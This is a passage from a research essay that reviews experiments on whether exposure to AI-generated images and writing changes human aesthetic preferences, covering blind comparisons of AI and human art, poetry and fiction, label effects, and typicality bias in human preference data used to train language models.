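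Averageness also doesn't fully explain why faces are attractive. In *Dissociating averageness and attractiveness*, DeBruine, Jones and colleagues describe earlier evidence that exaggerating the features of very attractive faces makes them less average but more attractive.

Someone who had never seen AI output could still like a generator's house style, because they would have spent a lifetime looking at human pictures and reading human prose. Generators learn from enormous amounts of human work, so the details they fill in may be close to the human average. The result would be easy to take in and seem like a good example of its kind.

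This is a conjecture, and it cannot be true of every feature. Clear sentences and centred portraits may well be close to the human average, but stories about lighthouse keepers called Elias are not. Researchers would therefore need to measure a style's typicality one feature at a time.

Measuring fluency would not settle the question either, because a quick, comfortable reading could come from familiarity or from typicality. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* lists the two separately among the things that ease of processing can signal.

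### Two raters

Two hypothetical raters, Ana and Ben, choose between pairs of pictures without knowing who or what made them. Ana has never seen an AI image, while Ben has judged 10,000 images from one generator. One picture in each pair has that generator's house style, and the other is equally well made but less typical of human work.

| Ana chooses the house style | Ben chooses the house style | Likeliest explanation |
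|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Typicality, with no effect of exposure |
| 50% | 60% | Exposure |
| 60% | 70% | Typicality and exposure |
| 60% | 45% | Typicality, then satiation or a sharper eye for flaws |

In the third case, the Bradley-Terry formula converts Ana's 60% into a reward gap of 0.41 and Ben's 70% into one of 0.85. If the raters differ only in exposure, then exposure accounts for the 0.44 difference, or about half of Ben's gap. If the pictures are not equally good, quality explains some of the preference attributed to typicality in the table. The difference between the raters would still suggest an effect of exposure, unless Ben's practice has changed how well he judges quality.

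Real raters would differ in other ways, and Ben may have judged 10,000 images because he liked them from the start. A fairer test would randomly assign many people like Ana to rate images from one of two generators with different styles. If each group's liking then shifted towards the style it had seen, how typical the styles seemed before the experiment could not explain the result, because liking for the same style would rise in one group and not in the other. Monahan and colleagues used the same logic with ideographs and polygons.

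Ben may also have changed without coming to like the house style more. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* links expertise to a stronger sense that unusual examples are uncanny, so he might choose the house style because the alternative now looks wrong to him. He may also have developed habits in using the rating scale. In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, people's ratings of sentences rose early on by about half a point out of seven and then stayed level. One possible explanation in the paper is that people settle into a pattern of rating. They were rating how acceptable the sentences seemed, not how much they liked them, but the same habit could affect Ben's scores.

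The hardest complication is that exposure can change what seems typical. DeBruine and colleagues note that looking at one type of face can increase people's preference for that type. After 10,000 images, Ben's idea of a normal picture may have moved towards the generator's. He would then like the house style because it seems typical, but only because he had seen so much of it. In the argument for a feedback loop, that counts as an effect of exposure. Ana's liking for typical pictures also comes partly from all the human pictures she has seen, but it is still independent taste, because the AI images she is rating did not produce it.

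## Experiments on repeated exposure to AI-generated work

To test the third premise directly, researchers would show a great deal of AI output to people with little experience of it and measure whether they came to like its style more without tiring of it. Nobody seems to have done this over weeks or months. In the closest experiment, participants saw each picture three times in a single sitting.

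### Surrealist landscapes, three times each

Smith (2025) made 42 landscapes with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for an experiment in her Duke University doctoral dissertation, *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*. Every prompt asked for a surrealist oil painting. She discarded pictures that had human figures, had obvious errors, or nearly duplicated another picture.

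Each participant first saw a random half of the landscapes, three times each, for three seconds at a time. Smith then told them that digital artists had made some of the images and AI had made the others, although AI had made them all. Participants rated all 42 landscapes on two five-point scales, one for liking and one from "definitely AI" to "definitely human".

Smith ran a pilot with 88 people, then repeated the experiment with 303 in early 2024. In the larger version, which she calls Study 8, liking averaged 3.13 for repeated images and 3.11 for new ones. To test whether this difference was negligible, she used a statistical model that assigns a probability to each possible effect size. For liking, 99.98% of the probability lay in a narrow band around zero, which her figures imply was about a tenth of a standard deviation on either side. She therefore accepted that repeated and new images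 were practically equivalent in liking.

A very small effect is still possible. The model's best estimate was a rise of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.07 and a 97% probability that the effect was positive. If each picture's appeal varies randomly by the same amount from one judgement to the next, a rise of 0.04 would lead a rater to choose the repeated picture over an equally good new one about 51% of the time. By comparison, earlier research cited by Smith found average effects of 0.22 for Chinese ideographs and 0.41 for polygons.

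Smith's text reports that repetition made AI images look more human-made in the pilot, but her table of averages shows repeated images scoring lower than new ones, at 2.99 against 3.19. The table's entries for new images match those from a different experiment in the dissertation, including the response time, so a copying error is likely. Study 8, which was larger and is more reliable, found averages of 2.93 for repeated images and 2.90 for new ones, and the model's estimate again met the criterion for practical equivalence.

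Smith had already tried repetition with abstract paintings by people and with Chinese characters. The table gives average ratings out of five.

| What participants rated | Earlier viewings of repeated items | New items | Repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for 64 abstract paintings | 3 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Liking for 20 abstract paintings | 3 | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| How moving the same 20 paintings were | 3 | 3.19 | 2.96 |
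| Beauty of 24 Chinese characters | 5 | 3.38 | 3.44 |
| Liking for 42 AI landscapes (Study 8) | 3 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

The 20 paintings in the second and third rows were those that had gained most from repetition in the first experiment. Repetition did not increase liking for them in the second experiment, so the earlier gains were probably due to chance.

Repetition did make the paintings less moving. Smith had asked this group of 84 people how beautiful, compelling or powerful they found each picture, and told them that a strange or even ugly one could qualify. She suggests that finding a new interpretation of an abstract painting at every viewing may be tiring. Surprise may also be part of being moved, and a picture surprises people most the first time. The effect of repetition depended on the question asked, so a company that only asks people which image they like could miss a decline in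 how much the images move them.

The Chinese characters were a check on the method, since ideographs are the classic material for mere-exposure experiments. The 36 students rated repeated characters slightly higher, but it was unclear from the model whether the difference was big enough to matter. Smith's procedure may therefore be poor at producing exposure effects with any material, which makes her result for AI landscapes less surprising.

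### What three viewings leave open

Study 8 compared repeated landscapes with new ones from the same generator in the same style. If liking had spread from the repeated pictures to the whole style, it would have raised both averages, and the comparison would not have detected it. Zizak's experiment with English consonants would also have missed this effect if she had compared the copied strings only with new ones that followed the rules. She could detect it because strings that broke the rules received lower ratings.

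To detect a similar spread of liking, Smith would have needed a second style, or a group that rated the landscapes without seeing any beforehand. She had such a group for the abstract paintings. Its 48 members rated the 64 paintings 2.81 on average, compared with 2.85 from people who had already viewed half of them. The small difference suggests that liking may not have spread much, although the two groups took part in separate studies. Smith had also removed paintings that resembled one another, which left little common style for liking to spread through.

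Participants also saw each repeated landscape for only nine seconds in total before rating it. Under the illustrative inverted-U formula given earlier, three exposures raise liking by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. An experiment that stops at three exposures cannot show where liking peaks or whether satiation follows. Many of Smith's participants had probably also seen AI images before 2024, and if early encounters count most, as they did in Cutting's study of Impressionist paintings, a few more seconds would add little.

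Smith thinks spacing may matter. Cutting spread his slides over a semester, while her participants saw and rated the images in one 15-minute session. She suggests that separate viewings may give people more memories to associate with a picture, and that a single laboratory session may be too short to produce the effect for paintings.

Study 8 makes it unlikely that a user who sees the same AI image several times in an evening will like it noticeably more than the images around it, as one version of the feedback argument holds. The version that concerns AI companies, in which months of rating change a person's taste for a whole style, remains untested.

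### Changes in judgement

Brief exposure to AI images can change how people judge other pictures. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results were White men. Participants picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager from photographs of six people of different races and sexes. They then saw the AI images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

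Participants picked the White man 32.36% of the time before seeing the AI images and 38.20% afterwards. A control group that looked at fractals instead went from 28.42% to 27.28%. The people in the test photographs did not appear in the AI images, so the effect had spread to new items, which Smith's design could not detect.

However, the participants were judging who was likely to hold a job. Someone can learn from a set of pictures that financial managers tend to be White men without coming to like White men, or the pictures, more. The change in judgement could still affect liking indirectly, by altering people's sense of what is typical, but Glickman and Sharot did not measure this or establish how long the change lasts.

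Another of their experiments resembles the feedback loop more closely. Fifty people looked at arrays of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, though the correct share was half. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new arrays as "more sad". New participants then judged each array before seeing the network's answer. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% at the start to 61.4% in the last block of trials. There was no such rise when participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's.

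The network exaggerated the bias because it could only output one of two answers. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers with a 3% tilt towards "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula estimates a probability, so a 53% preference in the data need not become a certainty during reward modelling. The participants also learned from seeing the network's answers, whereas a labeller who reads AI stories isn't told which one is better.

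Repetition can also make images seem more believable. *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media*, from AFTAU, an American organisation that supports Tel Aviv University, describes an experiment in which participants saw real photographs and AI-generated images, then saw them again among new ones. They judged the repeated images more credible, whether or not AI had made them. One of the researchers called this the first demonstration of the mere-exposure effect for images, but Zajonc had used photographs of faces in 1968, and finding an image credible is different from liking it.

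### Learning to recognise AI work

Exposure could also lower liking, even without boredom, by making people better at recognising AI work. Someone who reads a lot of chatbot prose learns its patterns and notices them in new texts. If they think less of writing they believe is AI-generated, they will like those texts less than a newcomer would.

Some people who often use language models for writing are very good at recognising AI prose. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine freelancers to judge 60 nonfiction articles. Half came from American publications, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to match their titles and approximate lengths. The four freelancers who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The five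 who often used them for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and fewer than 5% of the human ones.

Those five judged 240 more articles, including AI articles that had been paraphrased or made to sound more human using other prompts. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of all 300 articles. They received no training and no feedback on their answers. Many of their clues were words that AI overuses, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", but they also noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The freelancers who did not use models for writing tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of AI.

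Experience with AI may not fully explain the difference. Russell and colleagues found one very accurate freelancer and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. People who edit for a living may read more closely, whatever software they use. Recognition can also fail when a model changes. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, then a newer model, and none of those the model had rewritten to seem human. The study did not measure whether anyone liked the articles.

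People may learn to recognise images in the same way. *AI or Art?*, a student thesis from the University of Groningen, tested whether people can learn to tell AI images from art, and raised the possibility that everyday encounters with such images teach them. However, people's expectations of AI images can be out of date. In *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025) review studies in which participants tended to attribute abstract pictures to AI, perhaps because early generators could not produce convincing figures. The researchers propose testing whether this association fades once people have seen newer images.

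### When people believe that AI made the work

Researchers have mostly used labels to study the effect of believing that AI made something. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans to three groups. Two groups looked at one of three Midjourney pictures: a portrait, a river landscape or a castle in the clouds. The researchers told one group that AI had made the picture and the other that it was by Mika J. Baker, an invented artist. The third group saw no picture.

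Participants then rated how moving and beautiful the picture was on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.32 with the AI label and 4.93 with the human one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Since the pictures were the same, the label must have caused the difference. People with previous experience of generative AI did not react clearly differently to the label, although an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference.

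Bianchi and colleagues describe similar penalties for music and dance, and note that the penalty for AI art may arise mainly when people compare it with human art. According to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*, de Rooij found that AI labels consistently made works seem less profound and creative, but had only a small effect on how beautiful people found them. Some experiments, however, have found no penalty.

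Malecki and colleagues also tested whether seeing AI art changes people's opinion of AI. Participants who saw a picture with the AI label accepted AI as an artist slightly more than those who saw no picture (2.66 against 2.36 out of seven), but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers call this "mere exposure", although each viewer saw only one picture, once. They think a change of mind may take repeated exposure, more time or both.

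Recognition could offset the effect of familiarity. Suppose that recognising a picture as AI-made lowers its rating by 0.61 points, as the label did. If long experience raises a viewer's chance of recognising AI pictures from 20% to 90%, their average rating falls by 0.7 × 0.61, or about 0.43 points. The illustrative curve for repeated exposure peaks at a gain of 0.4, so the two effects would roughly cancel. However, a label leaves viewers more certain than their own suspicion does, so it may have a bigger effect.

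A penalty for seeming AI-generated would matter much less in ordinary preference data, because labellers usually know that both outputs came from a model. It would affect a choice only when one output seemed more typical of AI than the other, and it would then count against the model's house style. One apparent example is gwern's resistance to polished Midjourney images. If experienced raters recognise the house style and dislike it, their ratings could therefore help keep it from becoming entrenched.

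### Favourites that people believe are human

People who dislike AI art in general can still love particular AI pictures when the pictures are unlabelled. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the responses of the 11,123 participants. The median participant got 60% right. After judging the pictures, participants chose a favourite and rated their opinion of AI art from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

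| Opinion of AI art | Chose an AI-made favourite | Believed that their AI-made favourite was human-made | Judged correctly, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 59.8% |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 60.3% |

AI had made 52% of the pictures, so the people most negative about AI art chose an AI-made favourite only slightly less often than they would have by choosing at random. They were the most accurate group overall, but four in five of those whose favourite was AI-made thought a person had made it.

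In the study by Chen and colleagues, the AI pictures that the most negative participants chose as favourites looked human to 54% of other participants, against 38% for the AI favourites of the most positive group. Even among people who had chosen the same AI picture, the most negative were 8.9 percentage points more likely than the most positive to believe that it was human-made.

The pattern fits the idea that people like a picture less when they recognise it as AI-made. People who dislike AI art may rule out the pictures they recognise as AI-made and choose a favourite from the rest, including AI pictures that fooled them. But liking a picture could also lead people to decide that a human made it. Across all participants, people were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made when it was their favourite, even after Chen and colleagues accounted for how human the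 picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human".

In a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, participants rated each poem before judging who had written it. They rated poems they later judged human-written 0.89 points higher, out of seven, than those they judged AI-written. In other groups, participants rated poems 0.81 points higher when told that named poets, rather than an AI, had written them. The similar sizes of these differences suggest that private beliefs could matter as much as labels, but they don't establish whether beliefs changed the ratings or ratings changed the beliefs. Smith's participants also tended to like landscapes more when they thought them human-made, with a correlation of 0.38.

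Participants with more experience of AI art were somewhat better at telling AI pictures from human ones. Those who said they had almost none judged 58.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 64.9% for those who regularly made or critiqued AI images. In this experienced group, favourite pictures were 18 points more likely to be judged human-made, a little below the overall figure. The difference was only about 7 points among the 63 people who called AI art their job or greatest passion, although the margin of error for such a small group is wide. Experience may lead people to enjoy AI pictures without believing a human made them, or people who already enjoy them that way may be more likely to take up AI art.

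The test is weak evidence about whether people like AI's house style. Its organiser took AI pictures from people who make AI art, removed those with obvious defects, and chose styles that ranged from Renaissance painting to digital art. Many of the AI pictures that people loved may not have looked like AI.

### No record of raters over time

None of these studies followed the same raters as they saw more AI output, and no published study is known to have done so. The closest work that Malecki and colleagues cite is a two-wave survey by Latikka and colleagues (2023), but it studied attitudes to using AI in art. People who dislike AI art can still have AI-generated pictures among their favourites, which suggests that a person's attitude to the technology can change without affecting which pictures they prefer.

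Comparing light and heavy users cannot show whether repeated exposure changes people's taste, because people choose how much AI output they see. Those who like the style may keep using a generator, while those who dislike it stop. The remaining users would then like the style more on average even if nobody's taste had changed. The same could happen among paid raters if those who were bored quit first.

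AI companies probably have the records for a first test of whether repeated exposure changes ratings. Midjourney, for example, could check whether a user who has rated 2,000 pairs of images favours its house style more in later choices than in earlier ones. It would need to allow for changes in its models and in the images it offers for rating. Showing some of the same pairs to new users at each stage would help separate changes in the raters from changes in the images.

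## Why people often prefer AI work in blind comparisons

People often like AI work better than human work when they do not know which is which. One possible reason is familiarity, since most people now see a good deal of AI output and may have grown to like its style. An AI picture or story could also win because it is easier to take in, because it is closer to what people expect of a picture or story, or because they think it is better. A blind comparison removes the effect of labels, but it does not show which of these explanations is right.

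### Paintings and poems

In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues paired 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with 50 images that DALL·E 2 had generated in similar styles, from Baroque to Post-Impressionism. A typical prompt was "Paul Cezanne style still life painting". The researchers asked 127 people at an Australian university which picture in each pair they liked more. They didn't mention AI, and they mixed in 50 random pairs to disguise the purpose.

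Participants chose the AI pictures more often than chance (effect size d = 0.48). The average share of AI choices was about half a standard deviation above 50%. If the shares followed a bell curve, about 68% of participants chose the AI picture more than half the time.

Another 137 people knew that one picture in each pair was AI-generated and tried to pick it out. They did slightly better than chance, and were more accurate on pairs where the first group had favoured the AI picture (a correlation of 0.42). Differences in brightness and contrast did not explain the correlation. The features that helped people identify the AI pictures may also have made them attractive, or people may have guessed that the more polished picture came from a computer.

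van Hees and colleagues acknowledge that their choices may have favoured AI. They showed the pictures as small squares, which hides brushwork, and removed AI images that did not fit the artist's style. They also left out famous paintings. This denied the human works the advantage that Cutting found for often reproduced pictures, while DALL·E 2 had probably learned an artist's style largely from the famous works. A participant might have liked an imitation Monet because it resembled the Monets on posters. Exposure would then have helped the AI picture, but it would have been exposure to human art.

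Porter and Machery (2024) found a similar preference for poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the style of well-known poets. Readers liked them more than the poets' own work and were more likely to think a person had written them. They suggest that the AI poems were simpler and so easier to understand for people who knew little about poetry. The same readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for the incoherence of a machine. According to Smithsonian magazine, one participant complained that a T. S. Eliot poem made no sense and did not come from someone with feelings.

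*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) reprints one of the AI poems, an imitation of Lord Byron, as an example of technically sound but lifeless verse. The poem describes a beautiful woman with a broken heart and rhymes "above" with "love". It is easy to follow, and its opening, "She walks the earth with grace and pride", will sound familiar to anyone who half remembers Byron's "She Walks in Beauty". If readers prefer this poem, it is hard to tell whether that is because it is easy to read or because of their earlier exposure to human poetry.

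### Short stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published *Bot or not*, a much larger experiment on fiction, in 2026. In the first part, 1,682 people rated AI stories 6% higher than human-written ones for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Each person read one of six stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

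This comparison was not strictly blind. Sears and Weisberg told half of the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of its real source. Readers gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human, but the labels applied equally to both kinds of story, so they cannot explain AI's lead. The small number of stories is a bigger problem, because one dull human story out of six could produce much of a 6% difference, however many people rated it.

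In two further studies, 905 people read a human story and an AI story and guessed the origin of each. They did no better than chance. People who considered themselves experts in AI guessed more accurately, but self-described fiction experts did not. This fits the earlier evidence that experience with AI helps people recognise its prose. We can't tell from this whether experienced users like that prose more, because the guesses and ratings came from separate studies.

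Not every experiment has found a preference for AI fiction. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave 380 readers stories by either ChatGPT or students. Readers found both kinds equally entertaining but were less absorbed in the AI stories, apparently because ChatGPT used fewer personal pronouns. Sears and Weisberg's readers found AI stories more absorbing, so the result seems to vary with the model and the human stories used for comparison.

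Readers in blind tests sometimes prefer AI fiction to work by famous writers. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) reports that 20 readers slightly preferred two ChatGPT stories to one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence (2025) asked visitors to his blog to rate eight pieces of very short fiction, and the AI pieces scored higher on average. The bestselling novelist Robin Hobb was one of the losing writers, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. One of the human authors also took the test, and their two favourites were AI-generated. Lawrence warns that his test was not rigorous, and success in very short fiction may be a poor guide to success in the longer forms for which these writers are known.

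### Readers trained in writing

In the most informative comparison, two kinds of reader judged the same sort of text. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They gave these writers and three AI models the same instructions to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie.

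Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI one, without knowing which was which. They said which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 people with MFA training, who had also written excerpts but never judged their own, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

In a second condition, the researchers made a separate version of ChatGPT for each of 30 authors by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on that author's complete works. The table gives the odds ratios for both conditions. A ratio above 1 favours AI, and the percentages are the approximate shares of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

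| Readers and question | Ordinary models, with instructions only | Models fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained: closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA-trained: better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| College-educated: closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| College-educated: better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look more extreme than they were. Each one divides the odds that readers chose an AI excerpt by the odds that they chose a human one. Every win for AI is also a loss for a human writer, so the same preference counts twice. If p is the share of choices that went to AI,

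odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 5.42 therefore corresponds to 70% of choices, not the 84% one might expect. Similarly, MFA-trained readers preferred the human writing to the ordinary models' writing by a little under three to one.

The two groups still disagreed about the ordinary models. Trained readers clearly thought the human excerpts were better written, while general readers leaned towards AI. General readers also disagreed among themselves. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for writing quality, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. Their 57% is an average across people who wanted different things or chose casually. A developer who keeps only the average of such votes would get a preference that few individual readers hold consistently.

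The trained readers seem to have disliked the ordinary models' house style in particular. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the ordinary models' excerpts as AI-generated, but only 3% of the fine-tuned models'. Among the ordinary models' excerpts, those it scored as more AI-like were much less popular with trained readers. The effect was far weaker among general readers. Measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only 16.4% of the trained readers' penalty, so they were evidently reacting to other things as well.

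General readers did not mind recognisable AI habits in writing, but the results give little reason to think they had grown fond of them. They chose AI excerpts over human ones 57% of the time when most of the AI excerpts had these habits, and 70% of the time when almost none did. We can convert these shares into reward gaps with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the human excerpts as a common baseline. The formula then predicts that general readers would choose a fine-tuned excerpt over an ordinary AI excerpt about 63% of the time, and that trained readers would do so about 79% of the time.

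This comparison is indirect, because the ordinary condition used three models and all 50 authors, while the fine-tuned condition used one model and 30 authors. Fine-tuning also gave the model a particular author's voice as well as removing AI habits. Readers could still strongly like the usual AI style and like that author's voice even more. But if months of reading chatbot prose had made the usual style the main reason readers preferred AI work, AI should have lost votes when fine-tuning removed it.

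The gap between the groups shows that a blind preference for AI depends on who is reading, but it is harder to interpret because the groups differed in much more than their ability to judge prose. MFA graduates have probably read more contemporary literary fiction than most people, and the human excerpts came from writers with the same training, so some of the graduates' preference for human prose could be a mere-exposure effect. They may also use chatbots more or less than the general readers do. Expert judgments are therefore a useful addition to those of general readers, but they are not necessarily independent of familiarity.

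### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations could account for a preference for AI work in blind comparisons. They lead to different predictions about experts, newcomers who have seen little AI output, and people who read or view both works a second time.

| Explanation | Experts | Newcomers to AI output | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility: the AI work is easier to take in | Weaker preference, since they cope better with difficulty | Same preference as heavy users | AI's lead shrinks as the harder work becomes clearer |
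| Typicality: the AI work is closer to the usual human examples | Depends on which examples they know | Same preference as heavy users | Little change |
| Exposure: people have come to like AI's style | Same preference as others who have seen as much AI output | Little or no preference | AI's lead shrinks as the human work becomes familiar too |
| Quality: the AI work better meets the reader's own standards | Same preference, if they share other readers' standards | Same preference as heavy users | AI's lead holds or grows |

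Only the predictions about experts have been tested directly. The trained readers' rejection of ordinary AI prose fits the accessibility explanation. It also fits the typicality explanation, if phrases that seem natural to most people seem worn out to someone who has read them in many workshop stories. Quality more easily explains their preference for fine-tuned AI prose, because they had been willing to reject AI writing they found poor.

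van Hees and colleagues found no relationship between experience of art and preference for AI pictures. However, their participants rated their own knowledge of art history at about 31 out of 100 on average, so the experiment included few people who would count as experts. Expertise may also matter less for paintings, which are not as difficult to take in at a glance as a poem by Eliot is to read.

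People may prefer AI work because it is better, and this is difficult to rule out using expert ratings alone. If experts agree with general readers, both groups may have recognised the better work, but if not, they may just have different standards. To test this explanation, researchers would need to ask readers what they value before showing them any work, then check whether the AI work does better on those points.

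None of these studies compared newcomers with heavy users, which would be the best test of exposure. But ChatGPT had been public for less than two years when Porter and Machery published their findings, so few of their participants can have read enough AI poetry to acquire a taste for it. General readers were also enthusiastic about prose without the usual AI habits. Exposure is therefore the least convincing of the four explanations for these particular results, though it could still add to a preference that has another cause.

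Researchers have also done little to test typicality directly. The psychologist Cameron Jones, whom Il Foglio quotes, thinks that AI models learn to be "a sort of average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who can appeal to nearly everyone. An article in Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, likens the appeal of AI's predictable stories to the beauty that people find in averageness. Both describe the preference for prototypes that psychologists have found with faces and dot patterns. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure how typical each AI and human story is and see whether AI's lead disappears among equally typical stories.

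No one asked participants to return for a second reading, either. The experiments with challenging portraits and Thomas Kinkade's landscapes give some reason to expect that AI's lead would shrink if they did. An inexpensive experiment could test this for fiction. People would read a matched pair of stories and choose one, then read and choose again a week later. A control group would make its first choice in the second week, to separate the effect of rereading from a change of mood.

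Book sales roughly indicate how people respond to a text when they have more than a few minutes with it. Tuhin Chakrabarty also studied more than 14,000 self-published titles and found that those with signs of AI generation sold less than those without, according to Holloway in *News Summary*. Readers may tire of AI prose over the length of a book and stop recommending it. But buyers choose most books before reading them, and people who generate books quickly may spend less on covers and advertising.

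### Kitsch and easy pleasure

Klinge and colleagues combine accessibility and typicality in a single account, which also tries to explain why AI work can win votes and still feel hollow. They argue that language models produce kitsch, in the philosopher Tomas Kulka's sense. For Kulka, kitsch depicts subjects such as childhood or lost love, which trigger stock emotions, in a competent and conventional way, so that people recognise them immediately. It adds little to what people already think or feel about those subjects. A fridge magnet of the Eiffel Tower, for example, appeals to its owner because of their memories of Paris.

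Klinge and colleagues argue that language models almost inevitably produce kitsch. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, which teaches it to write competently and favours common phrases and subjects. Training on human ratings then rewards whatever most people like. Klinge and colleagues also argue that a model has nothing of its own to communicate.

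Researchers took ten human-written stories of about 500 words from the winners of a fiction competition. They had GPT-4o summarise each premise and write a new story from the summary. In the main study, 101 people compared the pairs without knowing who or what had written them. They enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of the comparisons.

Whether participants thought the AI story was kitschier depended on how they defined kitsch, which they chose from four definitions before they started. Those who defined it as emotionally charged content thought the AI story was kitschier 85.1% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who defined it as easy reading and 31.8% for those who defined it as bad art. The last group mostly enjoyed the AI stories, so they had little reason to call them bad.

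The best evidence for accessibility comes from the people who defined kitsch as easy reading. The estimated chance that they enjoyed the AI story more was 52% when they thought the human story was kitschier, and 80% when they thought the AI story was. However, there were only 17 people in this group, and enjoying a story may have led them to remember it as easy to read.

The claim that training makes kitsch almost inevitable is weaker. A model must also learn rare phrases to predict human writing well, so conventional output depends partly on how developers train and use the model afterwards. Chakrabarty and colleagues removed most of the clichés by fine-tuning, at a median cost of $81 per author, and trained readers then preferred the result to human work. Kulka says kitsch borrows someone else's style, so a defender of the kitsch argument could still call an imitation of Han Kang kitsch.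 That standard would also make the MFA writers' excerpts kitsch, because those writers were imitating the same authors.

Even if the AI work that readers prefer is kitsch, they are not necessarily making a mistake, because they still enjoy it. The poet Dorothea Lasky, whose work was among the human poems in Porter and Machery's study, told the Washington Post that it was "beautiful" if people had enjoyed the AI poems more. Smithsonian magazine reports that she did not care who had written them. Klinge and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that people want kitsch most when they feel vulnerable, so the preference may reflect a need for comfort more than bad judgement.

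Lasky's reply is a convincing defence of the reader, but it doesn't show that the poem people enjoy more on first reading is the better poem, or the one they would want to keep. A person may pick a comforting story at the end of a long day and, a month later, remember only the difficult one. Asking "Which story did you enjoy more?" measures only the immediate preference, so a developer who wants to know which story readers remember has to ask that separately.

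## The preference for typical text in human feedback data

Blind comparisons between human and AI work show what readers enjoy, but companies train their models mostly on choices between two AI outputs. The fourth premise of the feedback argument is that these choices partly reflect a preference for the familiar, distinct from quality.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who released their work in October 2025 and presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. In their example, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same pun each time, about a coffee that got mugged. Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse". Earlier researchers mostly attributed it to reward models or training algorithms. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters' choices are also a cause, so some repetition would persist even if the reward model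 and the training process were perfect.

### A reward with two parts

The argument starts from a simple model of what raters reward:

reward = true utility + α × log(p) + noise

True utility is how well the answer serves its purpose, and p is the probability that a base model assigns to the answer. A base model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing but has not been trained on human preferences, so it gives conventional wording a high p. The weight α measures typicality bias. If α is zero, typical wording does not raise the rating by itself, and if α is positive, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful answers. The noise is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

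To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed ratings that separate an answer's usefulness from its overall appeal. They used *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), in which an Nvidia model wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts and raters scored every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as the true utility and helpfulness as the reward. They found 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness score, then tested whether the answer with more probable wording tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

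Among pairs matched on correctness, the more typical answer tended to get the higher score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had a 59% or 60% chance of getting the higher score, depending on the model. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

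They also looked at 2,500 pairs from each of four other collections of preference data. They simply counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one, because most of these collections have no separate correctness scores. They repeated the count with five smaller base models.

| Collection | Who made the choices | How often the preferred answer was more probable |
|---|---|---|
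| TL;DR (OpenAI's ratings of summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
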